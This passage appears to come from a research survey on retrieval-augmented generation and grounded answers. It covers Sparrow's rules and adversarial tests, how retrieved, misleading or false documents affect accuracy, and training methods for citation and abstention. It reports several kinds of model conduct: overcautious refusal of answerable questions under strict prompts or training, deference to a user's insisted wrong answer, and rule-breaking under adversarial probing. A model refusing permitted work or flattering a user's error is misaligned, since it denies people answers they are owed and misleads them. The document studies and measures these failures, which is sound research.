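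WebGPT did better than its base model on the same test. Nakano and colleagues credit this partly to Bing's filtering and partly to instructing raters to value trustworthy sources. GopherCite passed on whatever Google returned. I would not conclude much from the gap between 54 and 22 percent, though, since the two teams graded answers differently.

### Sparrow

A system that can hold a conversation could ask what the user means. In their blog post *GopherCite*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) suggested that a future model might ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement. DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, could hold conversations, and its designers also wanted it to refuse harmful requests. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter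 model, using two kinds of reward model.

One kind of reward model predicted which reply people would prefer. Participants saw several replies to the same message, some with a search result as evidence and some without, and chose the best. The model could learn from these choices when evidence was worth showing as well as which answers were good. Sparrow's decisions about whether a reply needed evidence matched raters' judgments in about 90 percent of cases, although it was not trained directly on that question.

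The other kind of model predicted whether a reply broke a rule. Sparrow had 23 rules, including bans on threats, hateful comments, medical advice and pretending to be human. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and the researchers trained the rule model on the resulting conversations. Specific rules also made the grading more consistent. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged one general rule against harmful statements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

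DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that Sparrow gives a plausible answer supported by evidence 78 percent of the time when someone asks a factual question. That slightly overstates the result, because the 78 percent covers only the replies in which Sparrow showed evidence. It did so for 84 percent of the messages that called for it. Multiplying the two figures gives the last column here:

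| Model | Showed evidence when needed | Plausible and supported, where shown | Plausible and supported, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of 8 | 88% | 71% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on examples, best of 8 | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of 8) | 84% | 78% | 66% |

Sparrow's improvement is 17 points over the usual baseline, the 61 percent in the top row, but only 7 points over a prompted model that also picks the best of eight replies. In the last column, Sparrow does slightly worse than the model without reinforcement learning. That column slightly understates Sparrow's performance, because some of the replies without evidence were refusals of medical questions, which the rules required, and these are counted the same way as failures to find evidence.

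An answer can be supported by evidence and still be wrong, so the researchers themselves also checked the claims in 200 ordinary conversations. They rated 82 percent of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63 percent for a prompted model that never searched. Sparrow had both search and extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

When participants tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. DeepMind says the original dialogue model broke rules about three times as often, while *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article about the paper, gives its rate as 20 percent. But training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults or microaggressions. It also increased the model's preference for stereotyped replies, significantly on ambiguous questions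 in the BBQ test and slightly on the Winogender test. Both tests measure bias that appears across many answers, which rules about single replies do not catch.

### What Sparrow tested about the two goals

Sparrow's designers knew that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" breaks no rules but is useless. They plotted how often raters preferred each model's replies against how often it broke rules when people tried to make it do so. The version that combined reinforcement learning with choosing the best of eight replies did best on both measures. Training against both kinds of reward model could evidently improve both measures at once, at least compared with a prompted model.

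In a further experiment, Glaese and colleagues varied the rewards and found that training only for preferred replies made the model break rules more often. This is good evidence that pleasing raters can conflict with obeying the rules. But the researchers ran the test with evidence switched off, so it can't show whether evidence makes a model more likely to give harmful help. To find that out, they would have had to ask the same model the same harmful questions with and without search results, as RAG-Safety-Bench later did with other models.

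Sparrow often found convincing search results to support replies on medical or financial topics, and sometimes for stereotyped opinions, because the researchers had not blocked web forums. Such replies could be well supported and still break a rule. Glaese and colleagues give this as one of three possible reasons why compliance with some rules did not improve. The other two are that they had collected less data on those rules, to spare the raters, and that many of the people choosing preferred replies had never done the rule-breaking task and may have chosen violations without knowing it. They did not test which reason mattered most.

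The 78 percent figure comes from ordinary factual conversations and the 8 percent figure from adversarial ones, so even together they don't show what share of harmful replies came with good evidence. After reinforcement learning, the model also said "I don't know" less often. A reward for preferred replies would tend to have that effect if raters like getting an answer.

### What current systems kept

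DeepMind did not release Sparrow as a product. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, described it as a proof of concept that was not ready for deployment, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*.

Today's search agents use WebGPT's basic loop of searching and reading, but the rewards used to train them vary a good deal. Jin and colleagues, for example, replaced WebGPT's human comparisons with exact-match scoring.

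GopherCite's raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, which is close to the two checks that LLM judges make in FACTS Grounding. GopherCite also guaranteed that its quotations were word-for-word, which is less common. Entrants in the 2025 contest for RAG systems, for example, were asked to cite passages, and software cannot confirm that a passage supports a paraphrase by matching text. Models now also make some of the decisions about when to decline. In GopherCite, software outside the model applied a threshold, whereas in RefusalBench the model is instructed to decide for itself whether the passages are sufficient.

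From Sparrow, the practice of judging a reply against a written rule survives in judge models such as Granite Guardian.

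## When does retrieved evidence make answers more accurate, and when does it mislead?

Documents that contain the answer usually make a model more accurate. Documents that contain only part of the answer, related material without the answer, or an error can help or mislead, depending on the model and its instructions. In this section, "safety" means only avoiding claims that the evidence does not support.

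### Sufficient context

Retrievers rank passages by similarity to the question, so a system needs another test to tell whether the passages answer it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed testing whether the information in the documents yields a plausible answer, meaning one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. If it does, the question has sufficient context. Documents that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient.

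The rater does not need to know the right answer, so a system can apply the test to live questions. The rater also does not check whether the documents are true, so the leaflet with the misprinted limit of 80 mg counts as sufficient context for the nurse's question about Sorvadine. A leaflet that allows three tablets a day without giving their strength is insufficient.

People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents according to whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93 percent of their labels. Joren and colleagues then used it to label three standard test sets. The documents were sufficient for 77 percent of the questions in FreshQA, whose source pages people had picked by hand, but for only about 45 percent in Musique and HotpotQA, where many questions take several steps to answer.

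On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, the models behaved as follows:

| Model | Sufficient (63): correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient (52): correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

With insufficient context, Gemini answered 26 of the 52 questions and got 21 of them wrong.

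Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Gemini declined every question without documents and 18.6 percent with them. Claude's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Much of this drop is desirable, since the documents answer many of the questions, but the models also answered questions that the documents did not settle. Joren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that having any context makes a model more confident.

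Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the retrieved documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the documents probably caused only part of the increase.

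### Documents that contain the answer

A correct passage improves accuracy most on questions the model rarely answers correctly without one. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) had a model write three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one with the right answer, one with a false answer and one with neither. On events after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 answered 4.6 percent of the questions correctly without a passage and 86.9 percent with the correct passage. On earlier events, the correct passage raised its accuracy from 78 percent to 92.3 percent.

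Small models can lose more than they gain. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* separates the questions that a model answers correctly alone from the rest. If $p$ is the share of questions in each group and $\Delta$ the change in accuracy when documents arrive, the net effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = p_{\text{unknown}}\,\Delta_{\text{unknown}} + p_{\text{known}}\,\Delta_{\text{known}}$$

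*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 8.0 points on the 81.5 percent of questions the model did not know, but lowered accuracy by 51.2 points on the 18.5 percent it did know, for a net loss of 3 points. With oracle documents, accuracy still fell by 41.6 points on the questions the model knew, but rose by 4.2 points overall. Scoring was by exact match, so some of the answers counted as lost may only have been worded differently.

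### Documents that contain part of the answer

On the three standard test sets, the leading models in Joren and colleagues' study answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The documents list the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model must get the role from stored knowledge. Other correct answers are lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Stored knowledge probably explains most of the rest, though some correct answers remained after the researchers removed every question that the model could answer without documents.

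An answer completed this way is correct but unsupported. For example, a model might read that adults may take three tablets of Sorvadine a day and add the tablet strength from memory.

Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would prevent this, but the model would also withhold many correct answers. A search agent can instead look for the missing information. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that splits a complex question into parts and searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers.

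### Documents that are only related

*MUDDLE* (2026) cites work from 2023 showing that irrelevant text distracts models. It also cites work from 2024 showing that the effect depends on how the text relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents helped.

Newer models still often answer when the retrieved passage doesn't contain the answer. Lai and Huang gave six models such passages with questions about events after the models' training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 81 percent of the questions, GPT-5.1 60 percent and GPT-4.1-mini 27 percent. None of the six could answer more than 10 percent of the questions without a passage, so most of the answers they gave were probably wrong.

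Strict instructions can also make a model decline questions it could answer correctly. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the researchers told a model to answer only from the supplied text and gave it true but off-topic passages. It declined in all 147 runs, including on questions it answered correctly without passages. Even with ordinary retrieved passages, it was about six points less accurate than with none. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without documents, but after a poor retrieval it replied that it did not have enough information.

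The most misleading distractors are true statements about a slightly different subject. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage in January 2015, while the passage gives the figure for January 2016. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions of this kind for *MisleadQA* and tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When given only the true passage about the wrong year, place or person, the models switched to its answer on an average of 29.3 percent of the questions each had answered correctly without a passage. OLMo-2-13B switched 72.8 percent of the time, and the other five averaged 20.6 percent.

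Models are misled partly because they fail to detect the mismatch. When asked directly whether such a passage applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62 percent of the time. Even on questions where a model detected the mismatch, it still chose the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have made the same check while answering.

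Adding the correct passage cut the rate from 29.2 to 0.9 percent. This kind of near-miss distractor is therefore dangerous mainly when the retriever returns it without the correct passage. The models were small and did not reason before answering, and larger ones may do better.

### Documents that contain an error

When a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, a model that always follows the document will repeat the document's errors, while one that always relies on its stored knowledge will miss corrections.

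In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how models respond when a document contradicts their own answer. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, and altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 60.8 percent of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the document was right, it kept its own answer 4.1 percent of the time. Claude Opus's rates were 31.3 and 4.2 percent. Across all six models, the rate of following wrong documents over right answers ranged from 31 to 63 percent, and the rate of keeping wrong answers despite right documents ranged from 4 to 7 percent.

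The models were less likely to follow a document's error when it was implausible. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o repeated a document's false figure of 45 mg but rejected one of 300 mg. The models were also more likely to follow a document when they had assigned a lower probability to their own answer. Both tendencies are sensible, but neither protects against a small misprint in a dose when the model is unsure of the correct one.

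Which error matters more depends on how often the documents are wrong. Take the conflicts in which exactly one side is right, and let $s$ be the share in which it is the document. A model that always followed the document would be right in a share $s$ of these cases. GPT-4o's rates give

$$0.903\,s + 0.327\,(1 - s)$$

If the document is right in more than about 77 percent of conflicts ($s > 0.77$), GPT-4o would do better to follow it every time. For Claude Opus, the threshold is about 86 percent. A hospital's checked leaflets may well be right often enough to exceed these thresholds, but pages from the open web may not be.

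The newer study by Lai and Huang allows a similar comparison. Its basic prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed if there was a conflict. The first column below covers questions about earlier events that the model had answered correctly without the passage. The second covers questions about events after its training, which it could seldom answer on its own.

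| Model | Adopted the false answer despite knowing the right one | Failed to answer correctly from a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 17.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.1% | 13.4% |

The second column includes abstentions and unrelated mistakes, so it overstates how often a model kept a wrong answer. Following a false document is still clearly the more common error. A model wrote the false passages as fluent, news-style accounts with no named source, and a reader with no other information might have believed them too.

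Instructions about which source to prioritize changed these rates greatly. A prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge cut GPT-5.1's rate from 33.1 to 12.9 percent, while its accuracy with true passages on earlier events changed by less than a point. For o4-mini on recent events, where stored knowledge is unreliable, the same prompt lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Another prompt, which told models to check the passage but use it as the main basis for the answer, raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers across all the earlier events from 42.7 to 74.8 percent. Checking evidently did not catch errors that were coherent and on topic.

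A document with an error can still be better than no document. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, altered passages in four ways, such as by swapping a name or shifting a date. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0 percent of the questions correctly with the altered passages and 44.7 percent without any, presumably because the rest of each passage was still useful. In a harsher test, where the passages asserted common misconceptions, accuracy was 15.0 percent. The type and severity of the error evidently matter a lot. *RAGStress* (2026), which corrupted a knowledge base in four ways at three levels of severity, reports effects of 10 to 71 points across five models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

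### The position of the evidence

Retrieved documents may also contradict each other, and then their order matters. In the multiple-choice test by Wang and colleagues, a false passage alone misled models 75.4 percent of the time. With the correct passage added, it misled them 38.1 percent of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9 percent when the correct passage came first. The order made a difference of less than a percentage point when the other passage was true but about the wrong subject, and so did not contradict the correct one.

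Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, likewise found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence in seven models. Wang and colleagues put the passages after the question, so the first passage in their test was also the closest to the question. Either its order or its closeness to the question could explain the effect they found.

This differs from the better-known result of *Lost in the Middle*, an older study that varied the position of the relevant text in a long input. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* summarises the finding: models often did best when the evidence was near the beginning or the end. *Lost in the Middle* tested whether models could find evidence, while the newer studies test which of two conflicting passages they rely on. The newer result is worrying for a RAG system that lists passages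 in rank order, because if an outdated Sorvadine leaflet ranks above the current one, the model may give the old limit even though it has both leaflets.

### A wrong answer earlier in the conversation

The competing claim can also come from the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong answers that models gave without documents, then replayed them as hints, such as "My best guess without searching is c, but I'm not sure."

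In a small part of the study, five models received the hint together with excerpts that settled the question. None of the 180 responses repeated the hinted answer, and in an extension with two of the models, one of 132 did. Half of these responses came from a comparison condition without the hint, so the relevant count is 1 of 156. The first test covered only 9 questions, and the extension covered 16 or 17 per model. The models had no search tools here, so the result shows only that they could correct an error when given the evidence.

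A larger part, with 709 questions and four open models, had less reassuring results. The table shows how often an answer repeated a hint that the model had apparently stated with confidence ("The answer is c"). The table excludes abstentions and failed responses.

| Documents supplied | Answers that repeated the hint |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
| On topic, without the answer | 81.8% |
| Part of the evidence | 53.2% |
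| Passages containing the answer | 9.2% |

Most of the 9.2 percent comes from Nemotron. When its passages contained the answer, it repeated the confident hint in 27.5 percent of responses, and it repeated the wrong answer in 49.1 percent when a user insisted on it and asked for confirmation. The other three models repeated the confident hint in 0.6 to 3.0 percent. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b seldom agreed, but its accuracy fell from 94.9 to 82.4 percent, largely because it declined to answer more often.

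Two differences may explain why Nemotron did so much better in the small study. The small study used a tentative hint, and hints of that kind misled Nemotron in only 7.5 percent of responses in the larger study. The small study also used excerpts that a model had judged decisive, while the larger study required only that the answer appear somewhere in the passages.

### Failures of retrieval and failures of use

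Researchers can find out whether retrieval or the model caused an error by giving the model the right passage. If the model still makes the error, it failed to use the passage; otherwise, the fault was in retrieval.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, did this with 1,452 questions about charts, tables and complex layouts in real PDF files:

| Model | No document | Three retrieved pages | Whole document | Oracle pages only |
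|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% | 39.1% |

Imperfect retrieval lowered Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy by about 7 points, but even with exactly the right pages, the model fell 18 points short of a perfect score. Misreading explains part of that shortfall, since adding human transcriptions of the tables to the same pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points. Imperfect retrieval probably lowers accuracy on long documents more than these averages suggest, because many of the chart questions concern a single page, where retrieval cannot fail.

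A search agent has to open a page after finding it, which adds a step between retrieval and answering. Pagadala and colleagues tested two agents on about 25 questions each. When the agents searched unaided, a page with the answer appeared in their results less than half the time. When the researchers put that page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of attempts. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, listing 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 points but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, a change well within the noise.

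Putting the decisive passage directly into the input worked much better. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 attempts, 57 percentage points more than when it searched unaided, so nearly all its errors had come from not finding or not opening the evidence. Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of 52. In 19 attempts, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned nothing, even though the passage was in its input from the start. A better search engine would not fix those failures, because the model already had the evidence and did not use it.

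Missing pages and similar passages about the wrong year are mainly retrieval failures. Misreading tables, leaving search results unopened and favoring whichever passage comes first are errors in how the model uses what was retrieved. Both kinds of failure contribute when the model answers wrongly from insufficient documents, because the retriever missed the evidence and the model answered anyway. Training the model to resist distracting passages addresses only the model's part of the problem.

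Errors caused by false documents are harder to classify. If the model's stored knowledge includes the right answer, following the document is a failure of use. But on events after their training, the models in Lai and Huang's test adopted 72 to 94 percent of the false answers, and they had little stored knowledge to check them against. Only better sources, or a second document that contradicted the first, could have helped.

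## How are models now prompted and trained to keep to the evidence?

The simplest way to make a model keep to retrieved documents is to tell it to. But small models often answer even when the documents don't contain the answer, and some instead decline almost every question. Researchers have therefore trained models to recognise when the documents are sufficient. This training greatly reduces unsupported answers, but it usually makes models decline some questions that the documents do answer. "Safety" here means only avoiding unsupported claims, since none of these methods deals with harmful requests.

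### Instructions to answer only from the documents

A typical instruction is a simpler version of the one in *RefusalBench*. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) told models to extract the answer from the documents and added: "If none of the documents contain the answer, respond with NO-RES."

One study compared base models, which had learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the base version of Llama 2 7B answered 30.2 percent of the questions correctly when given five documents, and the chat version answered 19.2 percent correctly. But the base version seldom declined to respond when the documents lacked the answer. The chat version declined more often, though only 30 percent of the time when given a single document without the answer.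 Both declined less often when given more documents.

Part of the accuracy gap probably arose because chat models tend to be wordy and Cuconasu and colleagues cut answers off after 15 tokens. When the limit was 200 tokens and the models also had to quote their evidence, the gap shrank from 11 points to 2. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it shrank from 15 points to 8.

More recent small models also answer when they should decline. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, replaced the documents that contained the answer with distractors. Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters then gave the required refusal code on only 52 to 75 percent of the questions. Their other outputs either gave an answer or broke the required format.

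Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, found that models also err in the other direction. They gave each model two worked examples and five retrieved documents per question. ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI of questions with many answers, and ELI5 of requests for explanations. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered:

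| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 63.2 | 70.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.1 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 99.4 |
| *Questions the documents could answer* | *64.3* | *29.5* | *20.7* |

Phi-3.5 mini answered about as many ASQA questions as it should have, but it hardly distinguished between answerable and unanswerable ones. Its published scores imply that it answered 65 percent of the answerable questions and 61 percent of the unanswerable ones.

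The large models of 2024 also answered too many questions. On ExpertQA, another question set, the scores imply that the documents were sufficient for about 31 percent of the questions, but GPT-4o answered 66 percent, GPT-4 72 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74 percent. Lai and Huang's results show the same problem in the later models GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Whether a model declines to answer probably depends a good deal on how closely the documents resemble the question. The model that declined in all 147 runs in *In RAG We Trust?* had received plainly off-topic passages. Retrieved documents are usually about the right subject, which makes a missing answer harder to detect.

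Longer instructions can make a model decline more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tried prompts of 40, 195 and 1,965 words. As the prompt grew, Qwen2.5-7B declined 2, 35 and 63 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also 0.2, 14 and 30 percent of the answerable questions that came with web pages. With the longest prompt, three other models declined only about 24 percent of the unanswerable questions.

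Adding sensible-looking rules to a prompt can make a model worse at citing its documents. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, appended generic rules to a prompt that asked for cited answers from a given text. Qwen 2.5 7B then passed 9 of 30 test cases, down from 26, while Llama 3 8B passed 22, up from 19. A fuller set of standing instructions brought both models to 16, though it greatly improved their results on a separate test of strict formatting. Chance could explain the rise from 19 to 22, but not the drop from 26 to 9. The tests checked only for citation marks and expected words, not whether the documents supported the answers.

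### Trust-Align: pairs of good and bad answers

Song and colleagues built Trust-Align, a set of about 19,000 training examples that each pair a good answer with a bad answer to the same question.

They began with about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents and kept five that together covered the reference answers as well as all 100 did. They then mixed helpful documents with distractors in different combinations, which gave about 70,000 pairs of questions and document sets. Some of these sets contained only distractors.

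To write the good answers, GPT-4 combined the reference claims with citations to the documents. If the documents were insufficient, the good answer was a fixed apology for not finding one. The bad answers came from a Llama 2 7B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same kinds of question. About 41,000 of its answers contained at least one of five errors:

- missing or wrong claims
- answering when it should have declined
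- declining when it should have answered
- redundant citations
- citations that did not support the statement

Song and colleagues call all five "hallucinations", a much broader use of the word than usual. They ranked the answers by severity and kept the worse half.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains a model on the pairs without a separate reward model. For a good answer $r^+$ and a bad answer $r^-$, it minimises

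$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(r^+)}{\pi_0(r^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(r^-)}{\pi_0(r^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the model before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the bad one.

The researchers measured the results with TRUST-SCORE, the average of three numbers:

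$$\text{TRUST-SCORE} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F1_{GR} + F1_{AC} + F1_{GC}\right)$$

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. $F1_{GR}$ measures how well a model chooses between answering and declining, by averaging the F1 scores for its decisions to answer and its decisions to decline. $F1_{AC}$ measures correctness but counts only reference claims that the documents support, so a model gets no credit for adding a true claim from stored knowledge. $F1_{GC}$ combines citation precision and citation recall.

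A model can't get a high $F1_{GR}$ by answering every question or by declining every question. Of the 948 ASQA test questions, 610 are answerable. A model that answers them all gets an F1 of 78 for answering and 0 for declining, so its $F1_{GR}$, the average of the two, is 39. A model that declines them all gets 26, the same score Llama 2 7B got with prompting alone.

The next table compares Trust-Align with FRONT, an earlier method that focuses on citations. Both use Llama 3 8B. The two middle columns are percentages calculated from the published scores.

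| Test set and method | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Correctness F1 | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, FRONT | 98 | 0 | 62.3 | 66.1 |
| ASQA, Trust-Align | 35 | 32 | 53.9 | 88.3 |
| QAMPARI, FRONT | 100 | 0 | 13.5 | 20.4 |
| QAMPARI, Trust-Align | 11 | 50 | 35.4 | 58.8 |
| ELI5, FRONT | 99 | 0 | 19.0 | 44.7 |
| ELI5, Trust-Align | 10 | 65 | 20.8 | 50.2 |

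Trust-Align raised TRUST-SCORE by 13 to 36 points and beat the alternatives in 26 of 27 combinations of model and test set. But it made Llama 3 8B decline between a third and two thirds of the questions labeled answerable. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because a question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one reference claim, even if they leave the main question open.

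After training, correctness F1 rose for all nine models on QAMPARI, five on ELI5, and only two on ASQA. Song and colleagues explain that the trained models lose recall when they decline answerable questions, a loss that a model avoids by answering everything.

Most of the improvement came from the good answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on these alone gave a TRUST-SCORE of 66.5 on ASQA, compared with 39.4 for prompting and 69.2 for DPO. The model also needed examples of declining to answer. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, it answered every ASQA question, and its TRUST-SCORE fell to 59.0.

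Models with similar TRUST-SCOREs can behave very differently. On ExpertQA, which was not part of the training data, Llama 3 8B with Trust-Align scored 54.9 and GPT-4 with prompting alone scored 54.7. Llama answered 16 percent of the questions and GPT-4 answered 72 percent, when about 31 percent were answerable. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the good answers reduced the share of questions it answered from 66 to 37 percent. Its TRUST-SCORE rose by less than 3 points, because a fall in correctness from 42.6 to 28.9 offset most of the gains from better citations and better decisions about when to answer.

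### Separate rewards for correctness, citation and abstention

Preference pairs require a person or another model to write the good answers in advance. In reinforcement learning, software can instead check the model's own attempts. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Ground-GRPO. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

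Training has two stages. The first uses only 300 questions, all answerable, and teaches the model to find the answer and cite it. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and also rewards the model for declining to answer when it should.

In the second stage, a correctly formatted response to any of the nurse's questions would also earn 2 points, whatever it contains.

| Question | Response | Reward |
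|---|---|---|
| Adult dose, in the documents | 60 mg, with the right citation | 1.5 |
| | 60 mg, with the wrong citation | 0.5 |
| | 80 mg | 0.5 |
| | Declines | 0 |
| Children's dose, not in the documents | Declines | about 1 |
| | Any dose | 0 |

The 1.5 points consist of 0.5 for attempting an answerable question, 0.5 for a statement that contains the reference answer, and 0.5 for a citation that supports it. A wrong citation subtracts 0.5 points instead. An entailment model checks the citations.

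These values determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Let $q$ be the chance that the documents are sufficient. If the model could give a correct and correctly cited statement when they are, the average reward is $1.5q$ for answering and about $1 - q$ for declining, so answering is better when $q$ is above 40 percent. If the model expects to get the answer wrong even with sufficient documents, the average reward for answering falls to $0.5q$, and the threshold rises to 67 percent. By contrast, the exact-match rule that Jin and colleagues used for their search agent never rewarded declining.

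Sim and colleagues trained both models that reason in writing before they answer and ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. TRUST-SCORE rose by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 for the others. The reasoning models improved in all three parts of the score, by 8.0 points for correctness, 15.2 for deciding when to answer, and 11.3 for citations. The others improved mainly in their citations.

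After training, the reasoning models answered roughly 50 to 80 percent of questions. That is reasonable for ASQA but too high for QAMPARI and ELI5, where the documents contained answers to only 30 and 21 percent of questions, respectively. The models must therefore still have given many unsupported answers on those two datasets.

Training made some models worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's correctness F1 on ASQA fell from 62.5 to 51.3, and the model became slightly worse at deciding when to answer. Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning answered 1 to 4 percent of questions before training and all of them afterward. The first stage, which had no unanswerable questions, probably taught it to always answer. If all eight responses to an unanswerable question later contain an answer, they all earn the same reward, so the model has no better response to learn from.

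Other researchers have changed the reward for declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for search agents that first estimates the model's chance $p$ of answering each question correctly, then sets the basic reward for declining at $1 - p$. The reward for declining is therefore higher on harder questions, and the method adds a penalty if the model declines too often during training. TruthRL, another method, gives a lower reward for a wrong answer than for declining.

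### RSRR: a reward for combining documents

A model may have all the evidence it needs but fail to combine it. Reward Shaping for Refusal and Reasoning (RSRR), from Rajapakse and de Rijke, rewards a model when its written reasoning is more relevant to the question than any single document is.

The training questions come from BeerQA, where answers often require several Wikipedia passages. Each question has up to three versions: one with only helpful documents, one with helpful documents and distractors, and one with only distractors. In the last version, the model should output the code for declining.

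The new part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \text{Rel}(q, r) - \max_{d} \text{Rel}(q, d)$$

where a ranking model, $\text{Rel}$, scores how relevant a text is to the question $q$. It scores the model's reasoning $r$ and each document $d$. Suppose one passage gives the limit of three Sorvadine tablets a day and another gives the strength of 20 mg per tablet. Reasoning that multiplies the two to reach 60 mg should be more relevant to the nurse's question than either passage, so it earns a positive reward. Repeating one passage earns about zero.

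However, a high relevance score does not show that the evidence supports the reasoning, because invented reasoning about the right drug could also get one. Other terms in the reward limit this danger. A correct output earns a bonus that grows from 3 to 7 points during training, and an incorrect one receives an equal penalty. The reward also includes a score for general quality, a point for the right format, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

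Rajapakse and de Rijke trained Llama 3.2 3B with and without the relevance reward. These percentages are averages over four test sets, three of which were not used in training:

| Measure | Original model | Without relevance reward | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined when documents were insufficient | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Correct with helpful documents only | 43.1 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Correct with distractors added | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
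| Wrongly declined, helpful documents only | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |
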